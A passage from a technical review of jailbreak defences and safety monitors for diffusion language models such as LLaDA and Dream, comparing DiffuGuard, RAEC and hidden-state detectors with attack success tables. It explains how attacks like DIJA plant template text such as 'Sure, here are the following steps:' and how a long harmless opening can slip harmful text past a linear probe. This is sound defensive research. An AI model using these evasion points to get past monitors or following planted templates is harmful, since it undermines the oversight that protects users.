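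### Adding noise to the ranking

DiffuGuard's first component, stochastic annealing remasking, adds a random number to each candidate's confidence before the decoder ranks them. In step $n$, the candidate at masked position $i$ gets the score

$$s_i^n=(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i^n+\alpha_n R_i^n,\qquad R_i^n\sim U(0,1),$$

where $c_i^n$ is its confidence and $R_i^n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The decoder commits the $k$ candidates with the highest scores. With $\alpha_n=0$ this is the standard rule, and with $\alpha_n=1$ the choice of positions is completely random. Because early tokens have the most influence, the noise starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls in a straight line to zero at the last of the $N$ steps:

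$$\alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right).$$

The decoder adds the noise after each position already has a candidate, so the noise directly affects only the order in which positions are fixed. If the candidates are "Sure" and "cannot", the noise can cause "cannot" to be fixed first, but it cannot change "Sure" to "Sorry". The wording can change only later, when the network predicts the remaining positions from a different draft.

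The example above shows how much noise this takes. "Cannot" goes first if

$$0.70(1-\alpha)+\alpha R_3>0.95(1-\alpha)+\alpha R_1,$$

which is the same as $R_3-R_1>d$ with $d=0.25(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens with probability $(1-d)^2/2$ as long as $d$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.3$, $d$ is 0.58 and the probability is about 0.09. At $\alpha=0.7$, $d$ is 0.11 and the probability is about 0.40. Even completely random selection would only raise it to 0.50.

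When $\alpha$ is 0.2 or lower, $d$ is at least 1 and the noise cannot close the gap. With $\alpha_0=0.3$ and $N=64$, the schedule reaches 0.2 at step 22, so the noise can reverse this gap only in the first 21 steps. The chance of a reversal falls to about 4% by step 10. Even at $\alpha=0.3$, the noise can make up a difference of at most 0.43, so a refusal word with a confidence of 0.5 never beats a compliance word at 0.95.

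The noise also does not depend on what the words mean. If the refusal had a confidence of 0.95 and the compliance word 0.70, the same setting would fix the compliance word first about 9% of the time. Random selection therefore helps only if the prompts where compliance has the higher confidence outnumber, or matter more than, those where refusal does.

One complication is that the experiments ran at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often the decoder draws a word other than the most probable one, and at zero it never does. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, show that the standard rule throws away nearly all such words. In their toy model every position has the same 20 possible words, one with probability 0.1 and the others sharing the remaining 0.9. At a temperature of 1, each position draws one of the less likely words 90% of the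 time. But if even one position draws the top word, that word has the highest confidence and the decoder commits it. With $m$ masked positions and a top word of probability $c$, a less likely word survives the step with probability

$$(1-c)^m.$$

For 128 positions this is $0.9^{128}$, or about one in 700,000. Jeon and colleagues saw the same pattern in LLaDA, which still committed mostly top words as they raised the temperature.

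This matters when a refusal word is only the second most probable word at its position. Suppose that at position 1 "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" has 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder draws "Sorry" about one time in five, but then ranks it at 0.3, below almost any word drawn at another position, and masks it again. DiffuGuard's noise makes the decoder more likely to keep such a draw. Part of DiffuGuard's benefit may therefore come from keeping less probable words, and not from changing the order in which positions are fixed. Jeon and colleagues describe a rule that would separate the two effects. It chooses the position whose top word is most probable, then draws a word there and keeps it whatever it is. They tested this rule on mathematics and programming problems, not on jailbreaks.

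### The price of randomness

Li and colleagues compared several selection rules on LLaDA, which wrote 128-token answers in 64 steps. The first three data columns show attack success rates (lower is better), and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Selection rule | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
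| Most confident first | 23.95 | 93.65 | 98.65 | 74.68 |
| Fully random | 20.65 | 88.65 | 95.96 | 63.91 |
| Constant α = 0.3 | 21.00 | 89.81 | 97.12 | 67.55 |
| α falling from 0.3 to 0 | 21.00 | 90.00 | 98.08 | 71.65 |

Fully random selection lowers the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised requests by 3.3 points, but it also lowers the mathematics score by almost 11 points. In their introduction, Li and colleagues put the effect of greedy selection on the same collection at about 10.3%, which the table does not support. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.05, which would be consistent with a test of 2,000 prompts. With that many prompts, a 3-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so the effect, though small, is probably real.

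The falling schedule clearly improves on constant noise. It gives the same WildJailbreak ASR and recovers about 4 of the 7 points lost on GSM8K. This supports the idea behind the schedule, since removing the late noise did not measurably reduce safety. In all four models that Li and colleagues tested, more randomness led to fewer harmful answers but also to higher perplexity, meaning less fluent text.

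Reordering does almost nothing on LLaDA against the two jailbreaks built for diffusion models. PAD still succeeds 90.00% of the time and DIJA 98.08%. If the text these attacks plant makes every top candidate continue the attacker's template, committing the candidates in a different order produces much the same answer. Dream is a partial exception, as the falling schedule reduced DIJA's success from 99.23% to 80.19% but left PAD's at 98.08%.

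The results look more promising against AutoDAN, which rewrites the prompt but not the draft. Its ASR on LLaDA fell from 39.23% to 29.62% with random selection and 34.42% with constant noise. Li and colleagues report 16.73% for the falling schedule, but this is exactly their result for the full DiffuGuard system with a self-reminder added. The reminder probably accounts for most of that drop.

More noise at the start seems to buy more safety. The next table varies $\alpha_0$, with zero standing for the ordinary rule.

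| α₀ | LLaDA: WildJailbreak ASR | LLaDA: GSM8K | Dream: WildJailbreak ASR | Dream: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.95 | 74.68 | 3.30 | 77.48 |
| 0.3 | 21.00 | 71.65 | 2.35 | 76.35 |
| 0.6 | 14.55 | 70.74 | 2.00 | 75.36 |
| 0.9 | 13.35 | 67.25 | 1.85 | 72.10 |

On these numbers 0.6 is a much better setting for LLaDA than 0.3, which Li and colleagues used in their main experiments. It lowers the ASR by another 6.45 points for less than one point of mathematics. Dream has little to gain, because it already refused nearly all of these prompts. (The settings list 0.7 as Dream's default, but its main results match the row for 0.3.)

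The LLaDA column is hard to reconcile with the earlier table. A schedule that falls from 0.6 to 0 has an average $\alpha$ of 0.3, yet it beats a constant 0.3 by more than 6 points. Concentrating the noise in the early steps could explain this only if randomness in the later steps makes answers more harmful, because fully random selection has even more early noise and its ASR was 20.65%. Li and colleagues offer no explanation, and a difference in some unreported setting is at least as likely. The 3-point gain looks safer to rely on than the 10-point one until someone repeats the sweep.

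Jeung and colleagues provide an independent check by attacking the undefended models under several decoding orders. On LLaDA, switching from confidence order to random order changed PAIR's ASR from 76.3% to 73.1%, ReNeLLM's from 56.3% to 58.1% and DIJA's from 83.1% to 76.9%. On LLaDA-1.5, random order raised PAIR's ASR from 70.0% to 75.0%. The only large change was on Dream, where ReNeLLM's ASR fell from 40.6% to 11.9%, but this may not be a safety gain. When Jeung and colleagues made Dream write from right to left, the same attack's ASR fell to zero because the model produced mostly end-of-text tokens, and random order could be causing a milder form of the same failure. Lee and colleagues also found that the complete DiffuGuard system raised Dream's average ASR on JailbreakBench from 18.5% to 42.2%.

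### Committing refusals early

RAEC is based on the observation that models refuse early or not at all. When LLaDA and Dream refused, "sorry" and "can't" became top candidates within the first 8% of the denoising steps and the first 8% of the answer. The safe answers were also very uniform. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, 97% of LLaDA's safe answers followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

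Wang and colleagues then measured how long the refusal signal lasted. They counted it as active at a position while the combined probability of all refusal words stayed above a threshold, and recorded the longest unbroken run of active steps before the decoder filled the position. In LLaDA the run averaged 21.28 steps for answers that ended safely and 7.41 for unsafe ones, and in Dream it averaged 18.77 and 4.86. A refusal word had been a top candidate in 96% of Dream's unsafe answers, but Dream committed one only 2% of the time. So a decoder usually has several steps in which it could act on the signal before it fades.

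To find the refusal words, Wang and colleagues compared each instruction-tuned model with its base version on harmful prompts. They kept the words whose probability tuning had raised most, averaged over the first eight steps and first eight positions, and dropped those that were also common in answers to harmless programming tasks. A second list has ten compliance words, including "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and "Step". The total probabilities of the refusal and compliance words at position $i$ are $m_{\text{ref}}^i$ and $m_{\text{cmp}}^i$. In each of the first eight steps, RAEC does the following for every masked position among the first eight that the standard rule has not just selected.

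1. It checks that the refusal words have enough probability, $m_{\text{ref}}^i\ge\tau$. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the same quantity on the harmless programming tasks, which is 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream.
2. It checks that refusal leads compliance, $m_{\text{ref}}^i\ge m_{\text{cmp}}^i+0.001$.
3. It checks that at least one refusal word is among the ten most probable words at that position.
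4. If all three conditions have held for three steps in a row, it commits the most probable refusal word there, in addition to the tokens that the standard rule commits. It does this at most twice per answer.

Suppose position 1 stays masked for the first three steps, with probabilities of 0.60 for "To", 0.04 for "sorry" and 0.02 for "Sure". The refusal words are far above the threshold and more probable than "Sure", and "To" is not on the compliance list. At step 3 RAEC therefore writes "sorry", although "To" is fifteen times more probable. RAEC thus changes which word fills position 1, whereas DiffuGuard's noise could at most have changed when it was filled.

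Wang and colleagues compared the two models with and without RAEC. The figures are ASRs in per cent, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text.

| Requests | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
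| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The HarmBench rows provide most of the evidence, because the starting rates on the other benchmarks are so low. The rise on StrongREJECT is about one answer in three hundred, and the drop from 8% to 6% on JailbreakBench is two answers out of a hundred. The ablation study shows that a two-answer difference is weak evidence. One of its variants applied RAEC only in the first two steps but still required the signal to last for three. As the algorithm is written, that variant can never intervene, so it should behave exactly like the undefended model. Yet its ASR was 5%, lower than the full method's 6%.

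A bigger problem is that DIJA's success rate against undefended models is far lower here than in other studies. Wang and colleagues report 8% for LLaDA on JailbreakBench, where Lee and colleagues report 85.5%. Jeung and colleagues report between 77% and 92% across three models and three collections. The judge explains only a small part of this gap, since two human raters who read the same answers as the judge put the rate at 12% and 14%. Most of the safe answers to DIJA also opened with the standard apology, which suggests that this version of the attack left the model free to choose its first words. RAEC's results therefore provide little evidence of how well it defends against DIJA at full strength.

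PAIR gives a fairer test of RAEC. The attacker, GPT-4o, could revise its prompts over three rounds. RAEC reduced PAIR's success rate against LLaDA from 48% to 36%, and the 48% is close to Yamabe and Sakuma's figure. ReNeLLM succeeded only 0.33% of the time without RAEC, compared with more than half the time in other studies, so its drop to zero with RAEC is not informative.

RAEC barely reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.22 points for LLaDA and 0.24 for Dream, and accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points respectively. Extending RAEC from the first eight positions to the whole answer cut LLaDA's news accuracy from 82.2% to 77.2%, presumably because refusal words then appeared in harmless answers. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but there is reason to expect some, because they set the threshold on programming tasks, where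 words like "dangerous" and "illegal" rarely appear. A harmless question about medicines or break-ins might easily exceed that threshold.

### When to delay and when to hasten

The two methods correct different failures. Noise should work best when a refusal word is already the top candidate at its own position but the model is slightly more confident in a word at another position. It doesn't need a word list, so it can also help produce refusals in other languages, or polite changes of subject that never use "sorry". The drawback is that the decoder adds the same noise to every request, including harmless ones such as mathematics problems, which explains the 3-point drop on GSM8K.

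Early commitment is useful when refusal tokens remain candidates from step to step but are never the most likely tokens at their positions. Reordering the top candidates could not produce the refusal in such cases. Early commitment leaves most ordinary answers unchanged, as the results on mathematics show, but it depends on the model refusing in a few predictable words.

Neither method can do much if the refusal never appears, as may happen with the nested requests that He and colleagues tested. Getting "sorry" into the first few positions also does not always stop an attacker who has placed text in the draft. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned model began by refusing and explaining why the request was illegal, but later in the same response it completed the planted phrase "Sure, here are the following steps:" with harmful instructions.

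Both methods also rely on the decoder taking many small steps. RAEC cannot act before step 3. In a 64-step generation of 128 tokens, the standard rule has committed four tokens by the end of step 2, and a single harmful token was enough to raise the ASR in Yamabe and Sakuma's anchoring attack. A decoder that finishes a long block in a dozen passes would have fixed a large share of it by step 3. Reordering also loses its effect when each step commits many tokens, because "Sure" and "cannot" may then be committed in the same step.

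One decoder could use both rules, using noise to hold back the most confident words in the first steps and RAEC to check whether a refusal lasts. But the noise might equally lead the decoder to fill the refusal's position with something else before the third step. Neither group has tried the combination.

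## Checking the draft before it is finished

DiffuGuard's noise affects every answer, which is why it lowered LLaDA's score on school mathematics by 3 points. A decoder that could detect when a draft is turning harmful could leave harmless drafts alone. A2D's early-stopping rule does this, but only in a retrained model. Other detectors work with an unmodified model, and most of them use hidden states, which the network already computes on every pass. These detectors differ in what they measure and in how much of the answer has been generated when they produce a result.

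### Comparing a prompt with its core

DiffuGuard's second component, block-level audit and repair, relies on a quantity that Li and colleagues call Safety Divergence. They assume that a jailbreak such as DIJA is a harmful request, the "malicious core", wrapped in a template. The model would probably react safely to the core alone, so a very different reaction to the full prompt suggests an attack.

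To measure the difference, the defence runs the model once on the core and averages the output-layer hidden states over all token positions, which gives the vector $\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}$. It takes the same average for the full prompt $p_0$ at the first denoising step, which gives $\mathbf{h}_{p_0}$. Safety Divergence is the cosine distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{SD}=1-\frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{p_0}}{\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_{p_0}\|}.$$

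The value is 0 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The alarm goes off at 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the core gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the full prompt gives (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the divergence is 0.04, so the defence does nothing. If the template shifts the average to (12, 5), which has length 13, the cosine is 56/65 = 0.86 and the divergence is 0.14, so the defence reopens most of the block and has the model write it again.

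Safety Divergence tests the prompt, because neither of its vectors depends on the words in the generated block. A refusal and a set of dangerous instructions would get the same score if they answered the same prompt. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the check as an audit of a finished block, and DiffuGuard acts only when the first block is complete. In the main experiments on the two LLaDA models and MMaDA, that block was the entire 128-token answer. Both vectors are available by the end of step 1, so DiffuGuard could calculate the score then.

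Someone also has to separate the core request from the template. The algorithm in the paper's appendix has a single line for this step, and the paper gives no procedure for carrying it out. The step looks easy in the printed PAD and DIJA examples, where the request is a complete sentence at the top and the template with its blanks follows. In the WildJailbreak example, the request is woven into a story about preserving knowledge in a dystopian future, so no single sentence can be extracted as the core. Another model would have to work out what the user wants, which is already much of the work of detecting the attack.

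The results fit this reading. Removing the audit sharply raised the success of PAD and DIJA, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak stayed at 21.00% for LLaDA and 2.35% for Dream, so the audit apparently changed no outcomes on those prompts.

A high divergence means only that the template has changed the model's internal state, not that anything harmful is happening. A recipe with blanks for the quantities might also produce a high divergence.

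### Classifying the first block

The detector that Lee and colleagues built uses text that the model has actually written, and it needs no separate core. Their decoder writes a 128-token answer in blocks of 32. When the first block is complete, the detector averages the hidden states of its committed tokens at one layer of the network, the 18th for LLaDA and the 20th for Dream. A logistic classifier turns the average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ into an estimated probability that the draft is unsafe:

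$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{h}}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The classifier has one weight for each entry of the hidden state plus the offset $b$, about 4,000 parameters in all. Lee and colleagues trained it on data from WildJailbreak. If $p$ reaches a threshold, the defence remasks the block and part of the prompt.

For LLaDA the threshold is 0.12, so the classifier flags a block even when it gives that block an 87% probability of being safe. Such a low threshold makes sense if missing an attack is much worse than rewriting a harmless block.

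Because the classifier is linear, averaging the hidden states is the same as averaging a score for each token. Suppose 24 harmless tokens score −4 each and 8 harmful ones score +2. The average is −2.5, which gives $p=0.08$ and raises no alarm, although a quarter of the block is harmful. A long harmless introduction could therefore hide harmful text that follows it. Text an attacker plants further on is easier to catch, because the network attends in both directions and the planted words influence the hidden states of the first block.

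Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.988 for LLaDA and 0.992 for Dream. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful draft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so the ranking is nearly perfect. They don't name the prompts behind these figures, and AUROC doesn't measure how many harmless drafts score above 0.12. With the whole defence running on LLaDA, DIJA still succeeded on 63.4% of the JailbreakBench requests. The detector may have missed some of those drafts, and the rewriting may have failed on others.

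### Following the model's hesitation

A single average at a single moment ignores how the draft developed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, use the hidden states from every denoising step. At each step $s$ they average over all positions and apply a linear probe, a classifier much like the one above. Its output $d_s$ is a signed margin, positive on the unsafe side of the boundary and negative on the safe side. A step counts as hesitant if the margin is smaller than $\tau$ in either direction, and the monitor counts such steps over the $N$ steps of the generation:

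$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[|d_s|<\tau\right].$$

If the count is no higher than a limit $\lambda$, the simple probe decides by majority vote over the steps. Otherwise, a stronger probe decides using the steps from the first hesitant one to the last.

Suppose that $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=3$ and the margins over eight steps are −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.3. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 are hesitant, so the count is 4 and the monitor passes steps 2 to 6 to the stronger probe. The simple probe alone would have given a majority result of "unsafe", by five steps to three.

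Hesitation is a good sign that the simple probe is likely to misclassify a prompt. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B, its F1 score was around 90% for prompts with no hesitant steps but only 55% to 77% for those with the most. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged here over the safe and unsafe classes.) Counting the steps at which the model's predictions for its next words were uncertain separated easy prompts from hard ones less well. About 81% of the prompts passed to the stronger probe were deliberately adversarial, compared with 47% of the whole test set.

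Liu and colleagues tested four LLaDA models on three collections of labelled prompts. WildGuardMix has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. ToxicChat has about 5,000 training prompts and 5,000 test prompts from real conversations, and OpenAI-Moderation has 1,680 prompts. Six of the eight baselines came from applying a linear probe and a small neural network in three ways each, to the last step, to the average over steps or by majority vote. The other two were larger networks that read the full sequence of steps. The table gives accuracy and F1 in per cent for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B. The recurrent network had the highest F1 of the baselines in every column, with one tie.

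| Monitor | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on OpenAI-Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step | 87.0 / 86.6 | 90.3 / 76.0 | 84.2 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 66.4 |
| Recurrent network, all steps | 88.2 / 87.9 | 97.0 / 87.6 | 88.1 / 72.2 | 68.6 / 67.8 |
| D²-Monitor, small neural network | 89.8 / 89.5 | 97.4 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 73.2 | 69.6 / 68.9 |
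| D²-Monitor, attention over steps | 89.6 / 89.3 | 97.4 / 90.1 | 90.6 / 75.3 | 71.3 / 70.5 |

D²-Monitor's gain over the best baseline is modest, at 1.6 points of F1 on WildGuardMix and 2.7 on ToxicChat, but it scored highest on every model and dataset.

These figures measure how well the monitor recognises harmful requests, because the labels apply to the prompts, not the answers. If LLaDA refuses a dangerous request, the correct label is still "unsafe". A decoder that used this monitor to trigger rewriting might therefore needlessly rewrite drafts that were already refusals.

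The monitor as tested also produces its result only after the last step, when it can block an answer but no longer steer it. The hesitation count never goes down, so a decoder could run the stronger probe before the last step, as soon as the count passed $\lambda$, although the probe would then get a shorter input than those it was trained on.

### Finding the responsible words

An alarm about a whole draft doesn't tell the decoder which tokens to reopen. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present a detector that can rank individual tokens. LLaDA-Guard is a version of LLaDA-8B that they fine-tuned to judge other models' text. Most guard models read a conversation and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard does the reverse, measuring how well it can predict the text when it is told that the text is safe, and again when it is told that the text is unsafe.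 For a passage $x$ with surrounding context $c$, the score is

$$S(x)=\log p_\theta(x\mid c,\text{unsafe})-\log p_\theta(x\mid c,\text{safe}).$$

The model estimates each term by hiding about 15% of the passage and predicting the hidden words, averaging over three random choices of what to hide. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, $\sigma(S)$ is the probability that the passage is unsafe.

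To rank the tokens, the method masks each one in turn and recomputes the score. The contribution of token $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=S(x)-S(x\text{ with token }i\text{ masked}).$$

For example, the request "how to pick a neighbour's lock" might score 2.0, which means an 88% probability of being unsafe. If masking "neighbour's" lowers the score to 0.3, that word contributes 1.7. If masking "lock" lowers it to 1.2, that word contributes 0.8. The decoder would reopen "neighbour's" first, although a list of dangerous words probably wouldn't include it.

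Lek and colleagues tested the ranking by rewriting unsafe prompts. They masked the highest-ranked tokens and had LLaDA-Guard fill them in under the "safe" label, until another guard model, Qwen3Guard, accepted the result or the editing budget ran out. With the largest budget, this worked for 60.7% of prompts, averaged over three datasets. Ranking tokens by LLaDA-Guard's attention weights, a common shortcut, worked for 53.0%. The gap was wider with the smallest budget, at 37.6% against 21.3%, which suggests that masking finds the decisive words sooner. Success varied widely between datasets, from 17% of the OpenAI-Moderation prompts to 99% of the XSTest prompts.

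All of this concerns complete prompts and responses. Masked diffusion models are trained on text with gaps, so the method might well work on drafts, but a draft that is four-fifths blank is a much harder case than a finished text with 15% hidden. With the default settings, scoring a 32-token block and then each of its tokens would take 198 predictions, more than the 128 steps Lee and colleagues' decoder takes to write the whole answer. It would make more sense to run LLaDA-Guard only after a detector that needs less computation has flagged the draft.

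### When to check

Lee and colleagues varied when the check ran on Dream, using the DIJA attack on the JailbreakBench requests. The attack success rate was 59.3% when the check ran after 25% of the generation and 76% when it ran at the end. Most of that increase was already present when the check ran after 75% of the generation.

An early check has little evidence to use. In LLaDA's first block, the harmful signal in the hidden states was weak at the start of denoising and became strong only in the later stages. A late check has clearer evidence, but by then the decoder has committed most of the answer, and any rewritten text has to fit the text it keeps. The experiment changed the timing of detection and repair together, so its finding that late intervention works worse doesn't show that late detection is less accurate. Late detection is probably more accurate.

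The size of the effect is uncertain. According to the same judge, Llama Guard 4, DIJA succeeded against undefended Dream 64.3% of the time, so the early check lowered the success rate by only 5 points, and the late check did worse than no defence. The model may have rewritten the reopened part to match the harmful text still around it, though the two figures may also come from slightly different settings. A second judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, labelled only 7.3% of the undefended answers harmful, and 11.3% of those produced with the full defence. Checking early is probably right, because committed text quickly limits what the model can still write, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for it.

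A decoder can also check the draft after every block instead of only the first. On LLaDA, this lowered DIJA's success rate from 59.3% to 52.6% but took more compute, while refusals on XSTest barely changed (15.3% and 15.0%). Lee and colleagues conclude that repeated checks bring no meaningful advantage, but the gain is larger than the early check's gain on Dream. Repeated checks also let the decoder reopen text that turns harmful after the first 32 tokens. With a single check, the defence can respond to such text only by steering predictions for positions that are still masked, which it does throughout generation whenever the draft looks risky. Neither gain is firmly established, because the tests used 100 requests and results varied by several points between runs.

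### False alarms and thresholds

When most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. On WildGuardMix, the version of D²-Monitor with the small neural network caught 84.9% of the harmful prompts sent to the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones, a lower false-alarm rate than any baseline's. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with those rates would catch about 85 harmful requests and flag about 634 harmless ones, so about seven out of eight alarms would be false. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because WildGuardMix contains many deliberately difficult prompts. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. Rewriting a harmless block wastes some computation and may change the answer slightly, whereas blocking the request leaves the user without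 an answer.

The other detectors have had less demanding tests. Li and colleagues checked DiffuGuard for false positives on 500 harmless requests written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found no significant effect. Safety Divergence responds to templates, so plain requests like these are an easy test for it. Lee and colleagues used XSTest and found slightly more refusals on the two LLaDA models, while Dream's refusal rate fell from 33% to 24%. These rates cover only the final answers from the complete defence, so they miss any false alarm that ended in a helpful rewritten answer. The detector may therefore raise false alarms more often than the refusal rates suggest.

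LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged about 12% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Qwen3Guard flagged about 20% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%, though Llama Guard 3 had a lower average F1 on the datasets that mix safe and unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts in NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of prompt injection.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether an unsafe prompt changes a detector's verdict on a safe response. They paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A detector that judges the response should give the same verdict both times. LLaDA-Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 6 percentage points with the unsafe prompts, while Qwen3Guard's rose by 42. Detectors based on hidden states may well have the same weakness, because the hidden state of every answer token also reflects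 the prompt.

A threshold on a probability is easier to choose if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts given a 70% probability of being unsafe are unsafe. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy. LLaDA-Guard's error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3.

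The hidden-state detectors need separate settings for each model. Lee and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.12 for LLaDA, 0.25 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.387 for Dream. DiffuGuard uses 0.1 for every model, but its results show that the same divergence means different things in different models. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

| Model and attack | No audit | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 |
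|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 90.00 | 88.46 | 66.73 | 59.62 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.08 | 96.15 | 55.96 | 51.92 |
| Dream, PAD | 98.08 | 75.00 | 46.15 | 31.15 |
| Dream, DIJA | 80.19 | 54.23 | 21.92 | 6.94 |

On LLaDA, a threshold of 0.3 is almost the same as no audit, and lowering it to 0.2 gives nearly all the benefit against DIJA. Most DIJA prompts therefore probably have a divergence between 0.2 and 0.3. On Dream, many attacks have a divergence above 0.3, and the ASR is still falling at 0.1, the lowest threshold that Li and colleagues tried. A lower threshold might stop more attacks on Dream, but its effect on false alarms is unknown.

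D²-Monitor copes better with new decoder settings than with new kinds of input. Liu and colleagues trained it with low-confidence remasking, and it still beat the baselines when the decoder chose tokens at random or wrote shorter answers. But when they trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation, its F1 on LLaDA-8B fell from about 89% to between 69% and 75%. Even these figures overstate how well it transfers, because they chose new thresholds using labelled examples from the new dataset. A small Llama Guard model that reads only the text, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 80.4% on ToxicChat and 74.5% on OpenAI-Moderation, but it has over a thousand times as many parameters as D²-Monitor.

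Liu and colleagues leave open how to keep such a monitor calibrated when the model's weights or the safety policy change. Further training can shift the hidden states that a probe was fitted to, so an operator would have to recheck the thresholds after every update. A policy change would require more than new thresholds, because the probe was trained on labels that reflect the old policy. If a service decided to permit detailed questions about drug doses, for example, it would have to relabel the training data and refit the probe.

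## Remasking the unsafe part and writing it again

After a detector flags a draft, DiffuGuard and the defence by Lee and colleagues both remask committed tokens so that the decoder can replace them with something better. DiffuGuard erases most of the answer and prevents the decoder from reusing the erased words. Lee and colleagues' defence erases the first block of the answer and most of the user's request.

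### DiffuGuard's repair

DiffuGuard makes a single repair, after the first block.

1. The decoder picks a random share $\gamma$ of the block's positions and masks them again. Li and colleagues set $\gamma=0.9$ in their main experiments. The prompt stays as it was, including any template that an attacker put there.
2. At each reopened position it forbids the token that stood there before.
3. It fills the masks again in 8 extra denoising steps, keeping the most confident candidates as usual.

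The ban works on the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If $z_i(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $i$, $\tau_i^N$ the old token and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reopened positions, the new logit is

$$z_i'(v)=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i\in\mathcal{R}\text{ and }v=\tau_i^N\\ z_i(v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A logit of minus infinity becomes a probability of exactly zero.

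In the LLaDA tests, the block was the whole 128-token answer, so the repair remasked about 115 tokens and kept 13. It filled those masks in 8 steps, committing about 14 tokens per step, compared with 2 per step in the original 64-step generation. The repair adds only one eighth more denoising steps, but the model predicts tokens committed in the same step independently, so they are much more likely to clash when it commits 14 at a time instead of 2.

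The decoder also cannot check whether the repair worked. Safety Divergence depends only on the prompt, so computing it again would return the same value, and DiffuGuard accepts the second draft whatever it contains.

### What the ban forbids

The ban can change a draft that ordinary remasking would usually leave unchanged. In the earlier two-word example, a model that had written "Sure … can" would put "Sure" back about nine times in ten if the decoder remasked only that position. With "Sure" banned, the model has to write "Sorry". After "Sorry", "can" has only about a 1% probability, so remasking the second position would almost certainly produce "cannot".

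Real vocabularies have more than two words, so forbidding one can leave another with the same meaning. Suppose that, given the surrounding text, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Sure", 0.15 to "Certainly", 0.01 to "Sorry" and 0.04 to everything else. Forbidding "Sure" and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 raises "Certainly" to 0.75 but "Sorry" only to 0.05.

The ban also applies to one position only. The model can therefore write the same sentence again one place to the right, unless the same token stood in two neighbouring positions. The 13 surviving tokens make it harder to shift the whole answer, but they are about ten positions apart on average, so the model can still move a phrase by adding or dropping a word. A wider ban could cover the whole block or include synonyms, but it would also forbid words that a safe answer needs. For example, a refusal to explain how to build a weapon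 may well contain the word "weapon".

After a false alarm, the ban rules out correct words. If a harmless answer contains "The total is 42" and the first three words are kept, the model cannot write "42" again in the next position. The ban also applies to the end-of-text tokens that pad short answers, because the published algorithm does not exempt them. For a 20-token answer in a 128-token draft, the repair would reopen about 97 padding positions and require a token other than end-of-text in each.

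The same happens when the model has already refused. The alarm doesn't depend on the answer, so a suspicious-looking prompt can trigger a repair that forbids "Sorry" in the position where the model wrote it. This may explain a result from Lee and colleagues, who placed a long role-play text before the JailbreakBench requests. Undefended Dream gave no harmful answers, but with DiffuGuard, 35.4% of its answers were harmful on average across two judges. The noise DiffuGuard adds in the early steps could also have contributed, since the test covered the whole system.

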